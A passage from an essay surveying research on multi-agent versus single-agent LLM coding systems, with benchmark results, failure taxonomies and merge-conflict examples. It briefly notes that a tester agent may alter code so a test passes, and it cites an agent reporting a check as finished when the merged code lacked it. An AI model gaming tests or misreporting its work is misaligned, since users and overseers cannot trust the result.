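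Agile has the best result here, but it took almost four times as long as waterfall, and one run lasted more than two hours. It also used more tokens than waterfall, though Ha and colleagues give two sets of medians. Their table has 30,787 for Agile, 29,783 for the V-model and 13,720 for waterfall, while their text has 30,408, 39,630 and 16,142. The V-model used slightly fewer tokens than Agile if the table is right, but the most of the three if the text is right. Waterfall used the fewest in both sets, about half as many as Agile.

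The evidence for Agile's better quality is weaker than the medians suggest. Ha and colleagues compared failure rates with an analysis of variance and got p = 0.041, which means differences this large would turn up about 4 percent of the time if the process made no difference. That is below the usual threshold of 5 percent, but they tested five measures, and a standard correction for that would lower the threshold to 1 percent. The test also shows only that the three groups are not all alike. It does not identify Agile as the one that differs.

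The choice of model had a p-value of 0.073 for the same failure rates, compared with 0.041 for the choice of process. These values are too close to support Ha and colleagues' conclusion that the process matters more for quality than the model does. Elsewhere in the discussion, they more cautiously call Agile's advantage in quality "tentative rather than conclusive", which seems right.

Even if the difference is real, sprints may not have caused it. In the Bosch study, only the Agile team could regularly revise code after testing it. FlowGen's waterfall team could also do this, and it came much closer to FlowGen's Scrum team than the Bosch waterfall team came to Agile. The obvious additions to the Bosch study's three groups are a waterfall team with a repair loop and direct prompting. Without a direct-prompting group, it is unclear whether the Agile team's 40 percent failure rate is better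 or worse than what the same models would have achieved in one step.

### A new process for every task

If no process is best for everything, a framework could choose one for each task. Lin and colleagues tried this in *Think-on-Process*, using ChatDev to develop the software.

The model chooses from 14 possible phases, with a few example sequences to guide it. The system records in a pool how often each sequence has come up and how often it led to a program that passed compilation. Because a good sequence can fail by bad luck, the system replays some of them, using this formula to decide which come first:

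```
priority(i) = 1 − Q(i)/N(i) + C · √( ln N / N(i) )
```

Q(i) is the number of successes of sequence i, N(i) is the number of times the system has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all sequences, and C is a constant, normally 1. The first term is the failure rate, and the second is large for sequences with few tries. In a pool with 1,000 tries, a sequence that worked 6 times out of 14 scores 0.57 + 0.70 = 1.27. One that worked 21 times out of 30 scores 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78, so the system replays the less proven one first.

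The system then keeps sequences with a success rate of at least 30 percent. It combines them into one flowchart using a process-mining algorithm, the kind businesses use to reconstruct their procedures from event logs. Another program turns the flowchart into plain text, which goes into the model's instructions for the next tasks.

With GPT-3.5, this description raised the share of programs that compiled from 30 to 67 percent for games and from 18 to 46 percent for educational software. With GPT-4, the share rose from at most 56 percent in every category to between 78 and 85 percent. These are big improvements, but compiling is a weak measure of success.

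The comparison is also with the model's own unguided proposals, some of which were very poor. The flowchart mined from the unfiltered sequences had 20 phases, including invented ones such as "UsernameSet" and "EmailSet". After filtering, 14 were left, the number the researchers had originally described to the model. Much of the gain may therefore come from teaching the model to use only the phases it was given.

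The experiment doesn't include ChatDev's ordinary fixed chain. In its developers' own evaluation, which used GPT-3.5 and requests from the same five areas, 88 percent of the programs from that chain compiled and ran. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, but these results don't suggest that a process designed for the task works better than the standard one.

### Which parts helped, and when

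Running tests and returning the results to the programmer is the borrowed practice with the best support. It made the largest difference in FlowGen, and in the ClassEval study it fixed 13 classes with DeepSeek-V3, though none with GPT-4o mini. The ablations of MetaGPT and AgileCoder also support it. But its benefit depends on the quality of the tests, and the V-model teams at the Bosch subsidiary show that more testers don't necessarily find more faults.

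Iteration seems to help mainly by giving agents another chance to fix errors. FlowGen's waterfall team got most of that benefit without sprints. Sprints could still be useful when requirements change or when a project is too large to write in one go, but these studies cover neither situation.

The evidence against requirements and design documents is weaker than it looks. A benchmark with automatic tests has to specify each function's name, inputs and outputs so that the tests can call it. This specification already covers most of what the requirement engineer and the architect would produce, so these two agents can only repeat or distort it. Planning has more to contribute when a user types "Create a snake game", which specifies almost nothing. There is little evidence for this, and the best of it comes from MetaGPT's experiment adding one role at a time on two tasks.

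A process also helps more when the model is unreliable in trivial ways. In FlowGen's experiments, direct prompting with the two GPT-3.5 versions from early 2023 scored only 20 to 30 on HumanEval, while all three processes scored about the same with every version. Lin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a process protects users when a model gets worse, but the low scores may simply reflect replies that included English text along with or instead of code. On one of these versions, Hong and colleagues raised direct prompting from 36 to 58 by adding an instruction to reply only with Python code. An agent team that runs its code would catch this error, but one line in the prompt can also prevent it.

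That advantage should shrink as models improve. The models in these comparisons date from between 2023 and early 2025, and several were the small, cheap models in their makers' ranges. Today's models leave much less for a repair loop to fix on tasks of this size, so repeating the experiments might well show smaller gains from testing but losses at least as large from rewriting the specification.

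The experiments also provide little evidence about the value of roles, although the frameworks are promoted for their roles. Lin, Shafin and Ha and their colleagues removed or rearranged activities, but didn't give the whole sequence to one agent. A single agent that reads the request, writes tests, runs them and repairs its code would perform every activity that clearly helped.

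## 2025: failures of role-based teams and the case for one agent

In ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgileCoder, one agent writes the code while the others wait, comment or check. The resulting programs still often fail. Since no two agents change the code at once, the causes must be in the instructions, the handoffs, the checks or the model itself.

### What 1,642 logs contain

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent systems, each recording every message, command and output of one run. Three of the systems work on software: ChatDev, MetaGPT and HyperAgent, which is a team of agents that repairs existing code. The other four are not specifically for software. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 87 percent, but they can't be used to rank the systems, which worked on different tasks.

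Annotators first read 150 logs without a fixed list of errors and built the list from what they found. Three of them then labelled the same logs independently and reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model labelled the full collection, and its kappa against the human labels was 0.77. The list has 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

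| Category | Share of failures | Most frequent kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for missing information (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

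Other charts in the same paper give somewhat different shares, so the decimals deserve little weight.

ChatDev's version of Wordle is a system design failure. In Wordle, players guess a five-letter word that changes every day, but ChatDev's program used a fixed list of words. ChatDev's chess program is a verification failure, because it got through review and testing by compiling, without being checked against the rules of chess. The Pygame recommendation that never reached the programmer of ChatDev's Gomoku game would count as misalignment. In one of the study's own examples of misalignment, an agent that operates a phone learns from the documentation that the username is a phone number, but it tries to log in with an email address, as its supervisor told it to, and fails.

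Much of the list would also apply to a single agent, which can repeat itself, skip a test or stop too early. Only three of the 14 kinds of failure seem to require a second agent or a role: breaking the rules of one's role, withholding information, and ignoring another agent's input. Together, they make up about 4 percent of the failures. The true share due to teamwork is probably higher, because a requirement lost in a handoff may show up in the log as one that the programmer ignored. Labelled logs of single agents doing the same tasks would settle this, but the study has none.

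*MASIF* (2026), a later study of hidden failures, kept only 1,048 of the collection's logs, dropping those without a checkable outcome and those it could not reproduce. *MAADBench* (2026) says such collections go out of date because newer models leave different logs and make different mistakes.

### Repairing ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues then tried to fix ChatDev. The original version got 25.0 percent of a set of small programming tasks right. Rewriting the role instructions, so that a subordinate could no longer end a conversation that its superior should end, raised this to 34.4 percent. Changing the workflow raised it to 40.6 percent. In the new workflow, work can return to an earlier step until the chief technology officer confirms the programmer has addressed every review comment, up to a maximum number of rounds.

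These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 programs out of 32, so the improvement is five programs and could be partly luck. On HumanEval, the same changes raised the score only from 89.6 to 91.5. Better instructions and an extra loop probably help, but most of the small programs were still wrong after both.

Cemri and colleagues conclude that teams of agents need better organization, as human organizations do, and that better models alone won't be enough. But the change that helped ChatDev most was a rule about when to stop checking, which a single agent could also follow.

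### Decisions that nobody wrote down

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argues instead for doing without the team. Its two principles are that agents should share their full history, not just individual messages, and that every action carries unstated decisions, which lead to bad results when they conflict.

In Yan's example, the task is to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One agent gets the background and another the bird. The first misunderstands its task and draws something like Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that doesn't move as it should. Giving both agents the original request makes such misunderstandings less likely, but the bird and the background may still differ in style, because the request doesn't specify one and each agent has to pick its own.

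These two agents work without seeing each other's results, but taking turns doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the architect of the to-do application writes in the design document that each task has a due date, stored as text, and that the list of open tasks is sorted by due date. While writing this, it has dates such as `2026-12-05` in mind, which come out in the right order when a program sorts them alphabetically. It doesn't write the format down. The programmer reads the document and chooses the format that a European user would type:

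```python
# what the architect had in mind
sorted(["2026-11-20", "2026-12-05"])
# ['2026-11-20', '2026-12-05']    November first, correct

# what the programmer stored
sorted(["20/11/2026", "05/12/2026"])
# ['05/12/2026', '20/11/2026']    December first, wrong
```

The program follows the design document exactly. A tester who tries two dates in the same month will see them in the right order. No member of the team has broken a rule. A longer document would have helped only if the architect had noticed that the format was a decision. A single agent would have had its notes on sorting in its context window when it wrote the code.

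Cognition had seen a real case of this in file editing. In 2024, many large models were bad at editing files, so developers had them describe a change in words and let a small model rewrite the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, one model usually both chose the edit and made it.

The waterfall team in the ClassEval experiment had a similar handoff, since its developer worked only from the design document. Shafin and colleagues gave the tester the original task, so a detail the architect left out could reach the tests but not the code. This may partly explain why, with GPT-4o mini, the share of individual methods that passed fell from 69 percent with direct prompting to 55 percent with the team.

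Yan's argument is strongest for tasks that fit into one context window. For longer tasks, Yan suggests using a separate model to compress the history into key details and decisions, but admits that this is hard to get right. Like a design document, the summary is a handoff, and it is hard to write because it isn't yet clear which details will matter later. A single agent on a long project therefore still has this problem, though less often than a team that hands over its work after every stage.

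*Don't Build Multi-Agents* has no measurements, and Cognition sells a coding agent. Its claim that teams were fragile in 2025 needs support from experiments.

### The same budget for one agent and a team

A fair experiment has to give both sides the same amount to spend. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) states this as a rule, under which researchers compare a team with the best single agent at the same total cost, including the cost of messages. For a chain of agents that pass on their work, the cost in tokens is roughly:

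```
cost  ≈  (L + 1) · x  +  2 · m · L

L = number of handoffs
x = tokens each agent spends on its own work
m = length of each message, which one agent writes and the next one reads
```

For example, a team of four agents with a budget of 20,000 tokens and handoff documents of 2,000 tokens uses 12,000 tokens on its three handoffs, which leaves 2,000 for each agent's own work. A single agent could use all 20,000 on the task. The formula slightly understates what teams can do, because writing a design document can be useful thinking as well as communication.

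*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) adds that teams in which every role uses the same model can end up processing the same text several times. When a model continues a conversation, the computer can reuse stored results for the text it has already processed, so only the new text needs full processing. Separate agents that don't share stored results each have to process the common text themselves. If four roles each need the same 10,000 tokens of project files, the team processes 40,000 tokens, while a single agent playing all four roles in turn processes 10,000. A framework can avoid some of this repetition by starting every agent's input with the same files, if the model's provider stores the results.

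The same paper proves that one agent can imitate such a team exactly, so that every possible conversation is as likely as it would be with the team. A model's reply depends on the text it receives, so if one agent receives the architect's instructions and inputs and then the programmer's, its replies have the same probabilities as theirs. In the paper's experiments, which included coding, a single agent matched the performance of teams built on one model and cost less.

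The paper's proof covers only teams whose members all use the same model, and the result about cost depends on how much text the members share. The proof is also not an argument against giving an agent a restricted view of the project. The single agent would have to discard the programmer's reasoning before it could imitate a reviewer who hasn't seen it.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports a broader experiment with matched budgets and the same tools. On financial analysis, which splits into independent parts, a team under a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than one agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. Adding agents helped little or not at all once a single agent solved about 45 percent of the tasks. Software development includes both kinds of work, since reading ten files to find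 a bug is easy to split up, but the design, the code and the repairs depend on each other.

How researchers match the budgets also matters. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the earlier study matched the average number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt, and describes no limit enforced during a run. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the centrally coordinated team 27.7. If they spread their reasoning evenly, the agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the team about 170. The team may therefore have done badly on step-by-step tasks partly because its members had so few tokens for reasoning on each turn. The newer study instead limits everything the agents write in each attempt, including hidden reasoning and messages. It reports the text they read separately, so the budget does not count the repeated reading that makes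 teams expensive.

Stronger models seem to weaken the case for a team further. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) repeats comparisons originally done with ChatGPT, this time using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The teams' advantage shrank across tasks and frameworks, while their extra messages still took time and money.

### Existing repositories

The evaluations of ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgileCoder used short functions and small new programs. Professional programmers mostly change existing code, which may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. No context window holds a whole repository of that size, so dividing the reading among agents should help, but the code also contains many more unstated decisions that can be lost in a handoff.

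There is little direct evidence from such tasks. According to *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), most coding benchmarks still evaluate only one agent's repairs or code. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) is an attempt to fill part of this gap. It turns problem reports from real repositories into team tasks in which each role has evidence, permissions and constraints that the others can't see. A solution counts as correct if it passes the SWE-bench tests. The benchmark is a good test of whether agents can pool what they know, but it is less useful for deciding whether to use a team at all, because it imposes the division between roles that a single agent would avoid.

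*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports results more favorable to teams. Several strong agents that divided up a coding task scored higher than one such agent, but they cost 3 to 7 times as much and took longer to finish in most configurations. The result shows that spending more on a team can produce better code, but not whether a single agent with the same budget could have caught up by trying several times and keeping the best attempt.

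*TeamBench* (2026) separates the roles more strictly than ChatDev does. Each agent works in a sandbox whose permissions stop it from doing another role's job. Across 13 models, teams rarely beat a single agent on average, and a team's gain depended strongly on how well the model did alone.

### Separate contexts for reading

The best argument for a second agent is that it can read material the first doesn't need to keep in its context. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which appeared one day after Yan's first article, describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts several subagents, each of which searches the web in its own context window and returns only its findings. In one test, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among its subagents and found the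 answer, while a single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

On Anthropic's internal research tasks, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone. But agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses almost four times as many tokens as a single agent. On a public test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the differences in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from the additional reading, which a single agent could not do within one context window.

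Handoffs caused trouble here too. When early lead agents gave instructions like "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip shortage while two others both investigated current supply chains. Anthropic then gave each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits. This works for research because a duplicated search wastes money but doesn't damage the answer. Anthropic considered most coding tasks a poor fit because fewer of their parts can run in parallel.

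Yan's position is similar. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* mentions Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with approval because its subagents usually only answered questions and wrote no code. The main agent gets the answer without the pages of searching that led to it. For the to-do application, a subagent could report which files read the due date, and the main agent would make the change.

### A reviewer that did not write the code

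By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents itself. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) still advises against having several agents write in parallel but recommends letting other agents advise a single writer. Devin Review, an agent that checks Devin's work, finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed change to a repository). About 58 percent of these bugs are severe, such as logical errors or security holes.

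The reviews were best when the reviewer started with none of the programmer's context, which contradicts Yan's earlier principle of sharing everything. After hours of work, the programmer's context window is full of old commands and abandoned attempts, and models tend to reason worse as their context grows. The reviewer starts with only the changes and looks up what it needs. It also hasn't seen the user's instructions, so it may question an insecure design that the user asked for and the programmer accepted.

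A reviewer's unstated decisions do less harm than an architect's because the reviewer's don't go directly into the code. Devin compares each review comment with the user's instructions and rejects those that are wrong or out of scope. Without this filter, the two agents could get stuck in a loop of comments and revisions.

The figures count bugs that the reviewer found, and Yan doesn't report how many it missed, how many comments were false alarms, or how many bugs Devin would have found by rereading its own code. The verifiers in *TeamBench* accepted many wrong solutions, which is a reason for caution. It also weakens the common argument, made by He and colleagues, that agents that examine each other's answers should arrive at a more accurate and robust solution. A second opinion from the same model can be just as wrong. The two results may differ because the tasks do. Looking for faults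 in a change is useful even if the reviewer finds only some of them, whereas a verifier that approves the final result has to find them all.

### Cheaper models for some roles

A team can also save money if only some of its members need an expensive model. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, a mixed team of 17 agents came within 1.4 points of a team of five strong agents at 70 percent lower cost. If the strong team cost 3 to 7 times as much as one agent, the mixed team cost about 0.9 to 2.1 times as much as that agent. Because the budgets are that close, this is probably the best evidence against the view that one agent is always better value. The result depended on where the team spent its computing power, so adding cheap agents at random would not have the same effect.

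*TeamBench* supports the same conclusion. A team with models from different providers matched the best single-provider team at about half the cost.

Cognition had its own fast model, SWE-1.5, do the work and consult the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it got stuck. This saved money, but SWE-1.5 was bad at recognizing when it needed help and at deciding what to ask. Giving Sonnet the full history and a broad question such as "what should I do?" worked better. SWE-1.5's successor, SWE-1.6, did better but still not well enough for Cognition. The arrangement worked well between Claude and GPT models, where the choice of model depended on which was better at debugging or writing tests. A framework that has a cheap model write the requirements would face a similar difficulty, because all the later work depends on them.

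### What a role adds when the model is the same

In most role-based frameworks, however, all the roles run on the same model. Calling an agent a "tester" therefore makes a difference only if it changes the agent's instructions, inputs or tools.

ChatDev's output got worse without its role descriptions, which suggests that different instructions have an effect, but they don't require a separate agent. Yan calls prompts such as "you're a senior software engineer" gimmicks.

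A better reason for a separate role is to give an agent different inputs. A subagent can read 50 files and report one line, and a reviewer can judge code without having seen the justifications for it. A second context window makes both possible, whatever the agent is called. It helps when it leaves out distracting text but hurts when it leaves out a decision the agent needs. A fresh context therefore suits a reviewer much better than a programmer, although a programmer in MetaGPT can look up the original requirements in the message pool.

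Giving roles different tools matters if the framework enforces the limits. A tester that has only been told not to change the code may still change it to make a test pass, which the permissions in *TeamBench* prevent. Nothing stops one agent with all the tools from doing this, so a separate tester can make a passing test more trustworthy even if it doesn't make the code better. Permissions can also come from outside the project. If only one department may read the customer records needed to reproduce a bug, as in the divided tasks of *SWE-Team-Bench*, its agent has to find the cause and describe it to the programmer's agent without passing on the records.

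## 2026: several agents editing the same code

Permissions can keep a tester from changing the code, but they don't help when two agents have to change it. This happens as soon as a framework adds a second programmer to finish sooner, and the usual role descriptions don't cover it.

### Dividing the activities or dividing the code

Roles divide work by activity, so one agent designs, another writes code and another tests. But conflicts arise between parts of the code, such as a function and its callers. If two agents are both programmers, their roles don't determine which of them may change a function or which other agents need to know about the change.

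In 1972, David Parnas argued against dividing programs in a similar way, in *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. His example program takes lines of text, rotates each line so that every word comes first once, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The obvious division has one module each for reading, rotating, sorting and printing, all working directly on the stored lines, so a new storage format means changing every module. Parnas preferred to have each module hide one decision that might change. If a single module stores the lines and the others get words and characters by calling its functions, a new format affects only that module. He concluded that basing the division on a flowchart of the steps is almost always a mistake.

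Parnas was writing about code, not job titles. But he thought of a module as an assignment of responsibility, and he hoped that separate groups could then work on separate modules with little communication. The stages of a development process are also a flowchart, so his objection carries over fairly well. In the to-do application, the format of due dates concerned the architect, the programmer and the tester, and the program sorted dates wrongly because two of them had different formats in mind. One agent could instead be responsible for everything that depends on the format:

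```python
# due.py: the only file that depends on how the program stores a due date
def parse(text): ...          # what the user typed -> a due date
def is_earlier(a, b): ...     # True if a comes before b
def show(date): ...           # a due date -> text for the screen
```

The agents working on other files then need to agree only on the interface contract, meaning what these three functions accept, return and guarantee. The contract is much smaller than the whole design, but the agents still have to get it right.

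### Taking turns

None of the three best-known frameworks has two agents write the same code at once. ChatDev and AgileCoder each have a single role that writes code. MetaGPT comes closest because it divides the work into one task per file, which would let several engineers code in parallel, but the team in its paper has only one engineer.

When agents take turns, each one starts from the latest version, so Git never has to combine two versions of the same lines. The next agent can still misunderstand or undo what the previous one did, which is why AgileCoder needs its dependency graph. Taking turns also gives up the speed that several programmers could gain by working at the same time.

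### A list, a dictionary and a clean merge

Suppose the to-do project has two engineers working in parallel. The design document in the message pool describes a function `find_tasks(tasks, word)` that "returns the matching tasks". One engineer writes the search, and the other writes reminders that use it:

```python
# search.py, by engineer 1
def find_tasks(tasks, word):
    return [t for t in tasks if word in t["title"]]     # returns a list

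# reminders.py, by engineer 2
from search import find_tasks

def reminders(tasks, word):
    found = find_tasks(tasks, word)                     # expects a dictionary
    return [f"Task {id} is due {t['due']}" for id, t in found.items()]
```

Engineer 2 expects `find_tasks` to return a dictionary that maps each task's id to the task. The engineers have created different files, so Git merges them without a conflict. The first call to `reminders` stops with an error, because `find_tasks` returns a Python list, which has no `items` method. Engineer 2 wrote its tests before `search.py` existed and used a stand-in for `find_tasks` that returns a dictionary, so those tests passed. Engineer 1's tests also passed, and both engineers followed the design document.

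Either engineer could fix this with a small change. But if both notice the error and each adapts to the other, `find_tasks` will return a dictionary while `reminders` expects a list, and the program will still be broken. Someone must decide which of them makes the change, because the role "engineer" doesn't determine this.

MetaGPT's message pool wouldn't provide one either. Both engineers can read the same design document there, but the document leaves the choice open. An agent starts work when its inputs arrive, and both engineers' inputs arrive at the same time, so the pool doesn't order their edits. Engineer 2 may have finished by the time engineer 1 posts `search.py`. The framework could still deliver the file, but it has no record that `reminders.py` relies on a dictionary, so it can't detect the mismatch.

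The same problem arises when the architect corrects the design, because engineer 2's context window may still contain the old version. To catch this, a framework would have to record which version of a document each piece of code relies on, and check before merging that the version is still current. AgileCoder's dependency graph would put `reminders.py` on the list of files to retest, but the tests that use the stand-in would pass again.

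### CooperBench: one feature for each agent

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well two agents cope with overlapping work. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library, and each must add one feature. The features are small, with reference solutions that change 52 lines in 1.4 files on average. The researchers wrote joint solutions that pass all the tests to make sure the features are compatible, but in 77 percent of the tasks the separate reference solutions conflict.

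Each agent works in its own copy of the code and sees only the description of its own feature. The agents can message each other at any time, and each message appears in the receiver's next prompt. At the end, the evaluation merges the two versions with Git. If the result fails, the evaluation tries keeping both sides' lines wherever they conflict, and then has a small model clean up the conflicting passages. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent writes both features.

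| Tasks solved, out of 652 | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Khatua and colleagues summarize the pairs' success rate for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 25 percent, around half the single-agent rate. Their counts give slightly higher figures, but the pairs still succeed more than 40 percent less often than a single agent.

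In a later version of the study, presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Even on tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone, pairs using the best models failed about half the time. So people can divide these tasks successfully, which is evidence against the idea that two small features in the same file are simply easier to write together, whoever writes them. Difficult code also doesn't fully explain the agents' failures.

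On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each additional agent brings another feature that has to work. If every feature had the same independent chance of success as in the two-agent runs, three agents would succeed 57 percent of the time and four 47 percent. The measured rates are well below these, though 46 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

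### Messages and merge conflicts

The agents spent up to 20 percent of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs solved 13.9 percent of the tasks without messages and 20.4 percent with them. But after the two further attempts to repair the merge, they solved 27.9 percent either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs solved slightly fewer tasks with messages (25.9 percent) than without (27.3 percent). Messages helped mainly with conflicts that a simple merge tool could also resolve.

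The agents were better at agreeing on where to edit than on what the code should do. Messages in runs without conflicts contained more line numbers and file names. Pairs whose first exchange included a plan had conflicts in 29 percent of runs, compared with 52 percent for the others. Easier tasks could partly explain this difference, but it held in seven of eight difficulty groups.

In one task, two agents had to extend a function that groups items in Jinja, a template engine for Python. One was adding an option to distinguish upper and lower case, and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The case option should be off by default, but the agent adding the reverse option also added the case option and reported it as on by default, and nobody noticed. The conflict was over a single word, and file names and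 line numbers could not reveal it.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to find out why coordination broke down, and sorted the causes into three groups:

- Expectation (42 percent): one agent clearly states what it is doing, but the other proceeds as if that code will not exist.
- Commitment (32 percent): an agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent announced a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as finished, but the merged code didn't contain it.
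- Communication (26 percent): the agents fail to exchange what they need. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

Each agent works in its own copy of the code, so it can't open its partner's branch to check a claim, as a human programmer would if they doubted a colleague's report.

A merge can lose one agent's work even when Git reports no conflicts. In the Outlines library, agent A added functions for registering filters, while agent B rewrote a class in the same file and predicted that Git would combine the changes cleanly. Git reported no conflicts, but A's functions were missing from the result, and the program stopped because it couldn't import `register_filter`. Khatua and colleagues attribute the loss to B's rewrite. However, Git normally keeps lines that only one branch has added, so A's final version may no longer have contained the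 functions.

In another run, a mismatch like the one between the list and the dictionary actually occurred. Agent A replaced a function `edit_file` with `edit_files`, which accepts several files, and told agent B. But B kept using the old function, which it could still see in its own copy of the code. After the merge, B's code received a list of file names and treated it as a single name, so the program looked for a file that didn't exist.

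### Newer CooperBench scores

In May 2026, the project behind the benchmark, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5:

| GPT-5.5 | Pairs of features solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents with shared Git | 329 of 645 (51%) | 3 min 26 s |
| A lead agent and a member | 390 of 636 (61%) | 4 min 23 s |

The two agents in the middle row could fetch and merge each other's branches, which the original pairs could not. Their deficit was only five points, compared with 20 for GPT-5. Better models and access to the partner's code may both have reduced it. The pair finished only about 24 seconds sooner than the single agent, and the real difference may be smaller because the single agent ran on a busier computer.

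Shared access also created a new problem. In 32 percent of the pairs, both agents ended up with identical code, and CooperBench describes cases in which they had adopted one feature and lost the other. Another 56 percent ended in a merge conflict, after which the evaluation used only agent 1's version. The remaining 13 percent merged cleanly. Since 51 percent of the pairs succeeded, at least about three quarters of the successes must have come from a version in which one agent had combined both features before the official merge.

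In one arrangement, a lead agent writes one feature and then integrates the other agent's work. CooperBench's user instructions say that the team's support includes a shared task list and a shared folder. The team beat the single agent by about five points but was slower, because the lead kept working for a median of 2 minutes and 12 seconds after the other agent had finished.

Most of the remaining failures come from integration. In 87 percent of the team's failures, no tests ran because the combined code didn't apply to the repository or failed on import. One agent still has to combine the code, and a mistake at that point can make the whole task fail.

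*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published score for a pair without a lead. Its system, which turns lessons from earlier failures into rules that the software enforces, solved 371 of 469 tasks, or 79.1 percent. The 469 tasks exclude 183 that Du and colleagues consider broken, a surprising number given that Khatua and colleagues had checked joint solutions. Counting the excluded tasks as failures would lower the score to 57 percent. But if they are broken and GPT-5.5 failed all of them, a single GPT-5.5 agent solved 77 percent of the rest. We therefore can't conclude much from the 79.1 percent alone about whether a pair beats one agent.

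A comparison on 47 tasks with the same model is more informative. Du and colleagues' system solved 28 tasks and a single agent solved 26, a difference that could easily be chance. The benchmark's ordinary pair of agents did worse than the single agent.

### ParallACT: separate requests from separate users

In CooperBench, the agents know that they have a partner. On a large project, two people may send their agents to change the same code without knowing about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a benchmark for this situation with 155 pairs of requests from 11 repositories. One request in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real programming tasks. The researchers wrote the other request for 27 pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol generated it for the remaining 128, followed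 by automatic checks and a human review.

In the 70 complementary pairs, the changes must share an interface, as in the example of the list and the dictionary. In the other 85, called contradictory, both requests change the same code in incompatible ways, so simply combining two correct solutions fails. The term "contradictory" is a little misleading, because a single program can satisfy both requests.

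One contradictory pair of requests concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for automating computer administration, that checks whether a variable name is valid. Request A tightens the rules, for example by rejecting letters such as "ř". Request B adds an option to accept names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. Working separately, A's agent rewrote the body of the function and B's agent added the option to the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but Git reported a conflict and no automatic method of combining them worked. The solution is to keep B's option and apply A's rules to each part of the name. A single agent given both requests found this solution, as did agents that took turns.

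Mediratta and colleagues compared several arrangements. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary. They also ran three open-weight models, each in two coding programs, on all 155 pairs. The last two columns average these six setups. When agents work in parallel, a pair counts as solved if the merged code passes the tests under at least one of three merging methods.

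| Share of pairs solved (%) | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58 | 77 | 46 | 59 |
| Turns: A, then B | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Turns: A, B, A, B | 50 | 80 | 52 | 70 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
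| Parallel, aware of each other | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| Parallel, with messages in a shared file | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Parallel, with agreed checkpoints in a shared file | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |

With Opus 4.8, the two unaware agents solved 8 of the 50 contradictory pairs, while one agent solved 31. When the single agent could debug its code against the tests, it solved 98 percent of the contradictory pairs, but parallel agents with access to their own tests solved only 38 percent, because passing those tests doesn't guarantee that the two halves fit together.

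In 58 percent of the contradictory failures of parallel agents, each half passed its own tests but no combination worked, and nearly all of these failures produced a Git conflict. In 53 percent of the complementary failures, the halves merged without a conflict but did not match in a name, a function's inputs or the data format. A merge tool alone would therefore have detected most of the contradictory failures but missed many of the complementary ones.

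### Turns, an orchestrator and messages

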